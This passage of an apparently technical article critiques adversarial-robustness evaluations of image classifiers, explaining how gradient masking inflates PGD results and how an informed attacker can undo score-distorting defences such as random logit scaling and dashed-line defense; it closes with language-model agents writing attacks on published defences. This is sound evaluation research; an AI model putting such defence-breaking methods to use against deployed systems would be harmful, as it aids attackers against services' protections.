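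AutoAttack also doesn't measure robustness to perturbations outside the chosen budget. According to Talluri, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences.

### Checking a claim about reinforcement learning

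In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with rewards instead of the usual supervised method. For each training image, the classifier picked a label, half the time uniformly at random and half the time according to its own probabilities. The reward was 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The resulting networks looked far more robust to PGD. The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10:

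| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| AutoAttack: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| AutoAttack: Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| Adversarial examples made on the supervised network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The researchers ran gradient-free attacks, which removed almost all of the advantage. The problem is clearest with the transferred examples, which left the new network with 8.29% accuracy, while PGD with full access to its weights left it with 55.77%. Zou and colleagues accept that the adversarial examples remain and that the training only makes them harder to find with gradients.

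The Square Attack row probably doesn't measure that attack alone. AutoAttack usually runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool, and the published figures never rise from one attack to the next. If the figures are cumulative, Square Attack fooled a further 1.8% of test images after three gradient attacks had failed on them.

The new network survived PGD more than half the time at an ℓ2 budget of 7.0. That is itself a warning sign, because the budget is about 21 times the average perturbation of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random class on a standard CIFAR-10 network. PGD may have failed because its steps were too long. Each had a length of 0.3, almost as long as that entire average perturbation. Successive gradients on the new network pointed in partly opposite directions, as one would expect if the steps kept overshooting. Their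 cosine similarity was about −0.2, compared with 0.8 on the supervised network. Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls, found little difference between the networks.

Zou and colleagues also say that smaller gradients limit each step, but their version of PGD divides the gradient by its length, so a small gradient moves the image as far as a large one. They prove that the margin stays high if the attack stays close to the original image. The proof covers only the images that the attack reaches, whereas robustness concerns every image within the budget.

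The cause may be the longer training or the randomly skipped images rather than reinforcement learning itself. The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy when the chosen label is right and zero when it is wrong, so the method amounts to supervised training that skips some images at random. It also ran for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the supervised network. Training a supervised network for longer, with images skipped at random, would help to separate these explanations.

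Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more durable result. The combination kept 32.41% accuracy after all of AutoAttack, compared with 19.55% for supervised adversarial training. On examples transferred from the supervised network, it kept 30.88%, compared with 9.53%. These gains don't depend on a failing gradient. However, both networks were trained on one-step examples, so the comparison doesn't show that the method beats strong adversarial training.

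### Defences that distort the scores

Finite differences and Square Attack need scores from the classifier. A company that offers a classifier online can hinder them by changing the scores it returns without changing the label. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query, for example one between 0.5 and 10.

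Suppose an attacker darkens x_1, x_3 and x_4 by 0.05 in the grey image from the worked example and brightens x_2 by the same amount. This step helps the attack because it reduces A's probability lead over B from 0.23 to 0.11. But if the defence multiplies the logits by 1 for the original image and by 5 for the new one, the lead appears to rise to 0.55, and the attacker rejects the step.

On a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.85%. A wider range of multipliers, from 0.5 to 1,000, cut it to 43.05%. Dashtbani and colleagues then let the attacker average ten queries for each image. In that test, averaging raised the success rate from 40.48% to 55.48% for the narrower range and from 36.34% to 42.53% for the wider one.

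An attacker who knows the defence doesn't need to average out the random noise. The defence multiplies all the logits by the same random number before returning them, and that number cancels in any ratio of logit differences. The DLR loss is such a ratio, so the attacker can compute it without noise from one query. On the grey image it is −0.25 whatever number the defence draws.

Other defences change the scores according to a fixed rule. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (2022) makes the visible margin rise over some intervals where the true margin falls. Dashtbani and colleagues broke it by reversing the search whenever progress stopped, which raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) used a similar attack to reduce one ImageNet network's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

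Their own defence divides the true margin into intervals. Within each interval, the reported margin alternates many times between a rising line and a falling line, so an attacker who only compares scores can't rely on either direction. In the worst case across four search tactics, the same network kept 66.3% accuracy.

But an attacker who knows the settings can reverse this rule. With the default settings, each interval is 6 long. Between 0 and 6, the falling line returns only values up to 1.8 and the rising line only values from 1.8 up, so the attacker can tell which line applies. A true margin of 4 appears as either 0.6 or 4.6, and both (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 and (4.6 − 1.8)/0.7 give back 4. Fu and colleagues tested attackers who adapt their search, but an attacker can use the formula to undo the distortion and then run the standard search.

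Javeri and colleagues use a more elaborate defence called gradient confusion. For each query, it uses the network's Jacobian to calculate how the attacker's loss changes with the pixels. It then alters the probabilities so that the gradient they imply points in a different direction, while limiting how much the probabilities change in total and keeping the predicted label the same. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, this reduced the success rate of Square Attack, limited to 1,000 queries, from 97.90% to 33.83%.

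In their theory, the defence slows gradient estimation when the true and implied gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. But the angles they report for ten ImageNet images range from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, so an attacker following the implied gradient would still make some progress with small enough steps.

The adaptive tests were also weaker than the ordinary one. On the same network, plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images, while reversing the search succeeded on 30.12% and averaging ten queries succeeded on 24.04%. Averaging only wastes queries, because gradient confusion always returns the same scores for the same image. Javeri and colleagues treat 30.12% as the worst case, but plain Square Attack had already done better in their own results.

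Changing the returned scores leaves the weights and the decision boundary the same, so a white-box attacker can still differentiate the original logits and ignore the distortion, as with the removable tanh. Attacks that use only the predicted label, or that transfer images from another network, also avoid the altered scores. To measure the classifier's robustness, an evaluator should therefore run Square Attack on the original logits. Running it on the distorted logits tests only whether an attacker without the weights can exploit the returned scores.

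### Automating the evaluation

Complete attacks on many networks take a lot of computation, so some tools screen the networks first. Talluri's software measures how well a network separates the classes in its internal features, which is about 30 times faster than running an attack. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two put at least 90% of pairs of networks in the same order if there are no ties. The measure was developed on convolutional networks, and Talluri lists its use on vision transformers as an open problem.

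The software also checks for masking before it runs the compute-intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the check flagged did mask their gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the check missed, which matters more to an evaluator deciding whether to trust a good result.

Language models can go further and write an attack for a particular defence. Two agents tested on AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, had very different results on exercises and on researchers' published code, according to Talluri:

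| Agent | Simplified exercises | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on exercises | 75% | 13% |
| Using a stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

The agent that did best on the exercises was the weaker one on real defences. Talluri attributes the gap to complications that the exercises leave out, such as complex libraries and differences between software versions. The later team of agents that broke 37% of the published defences also did much better on the exercises.
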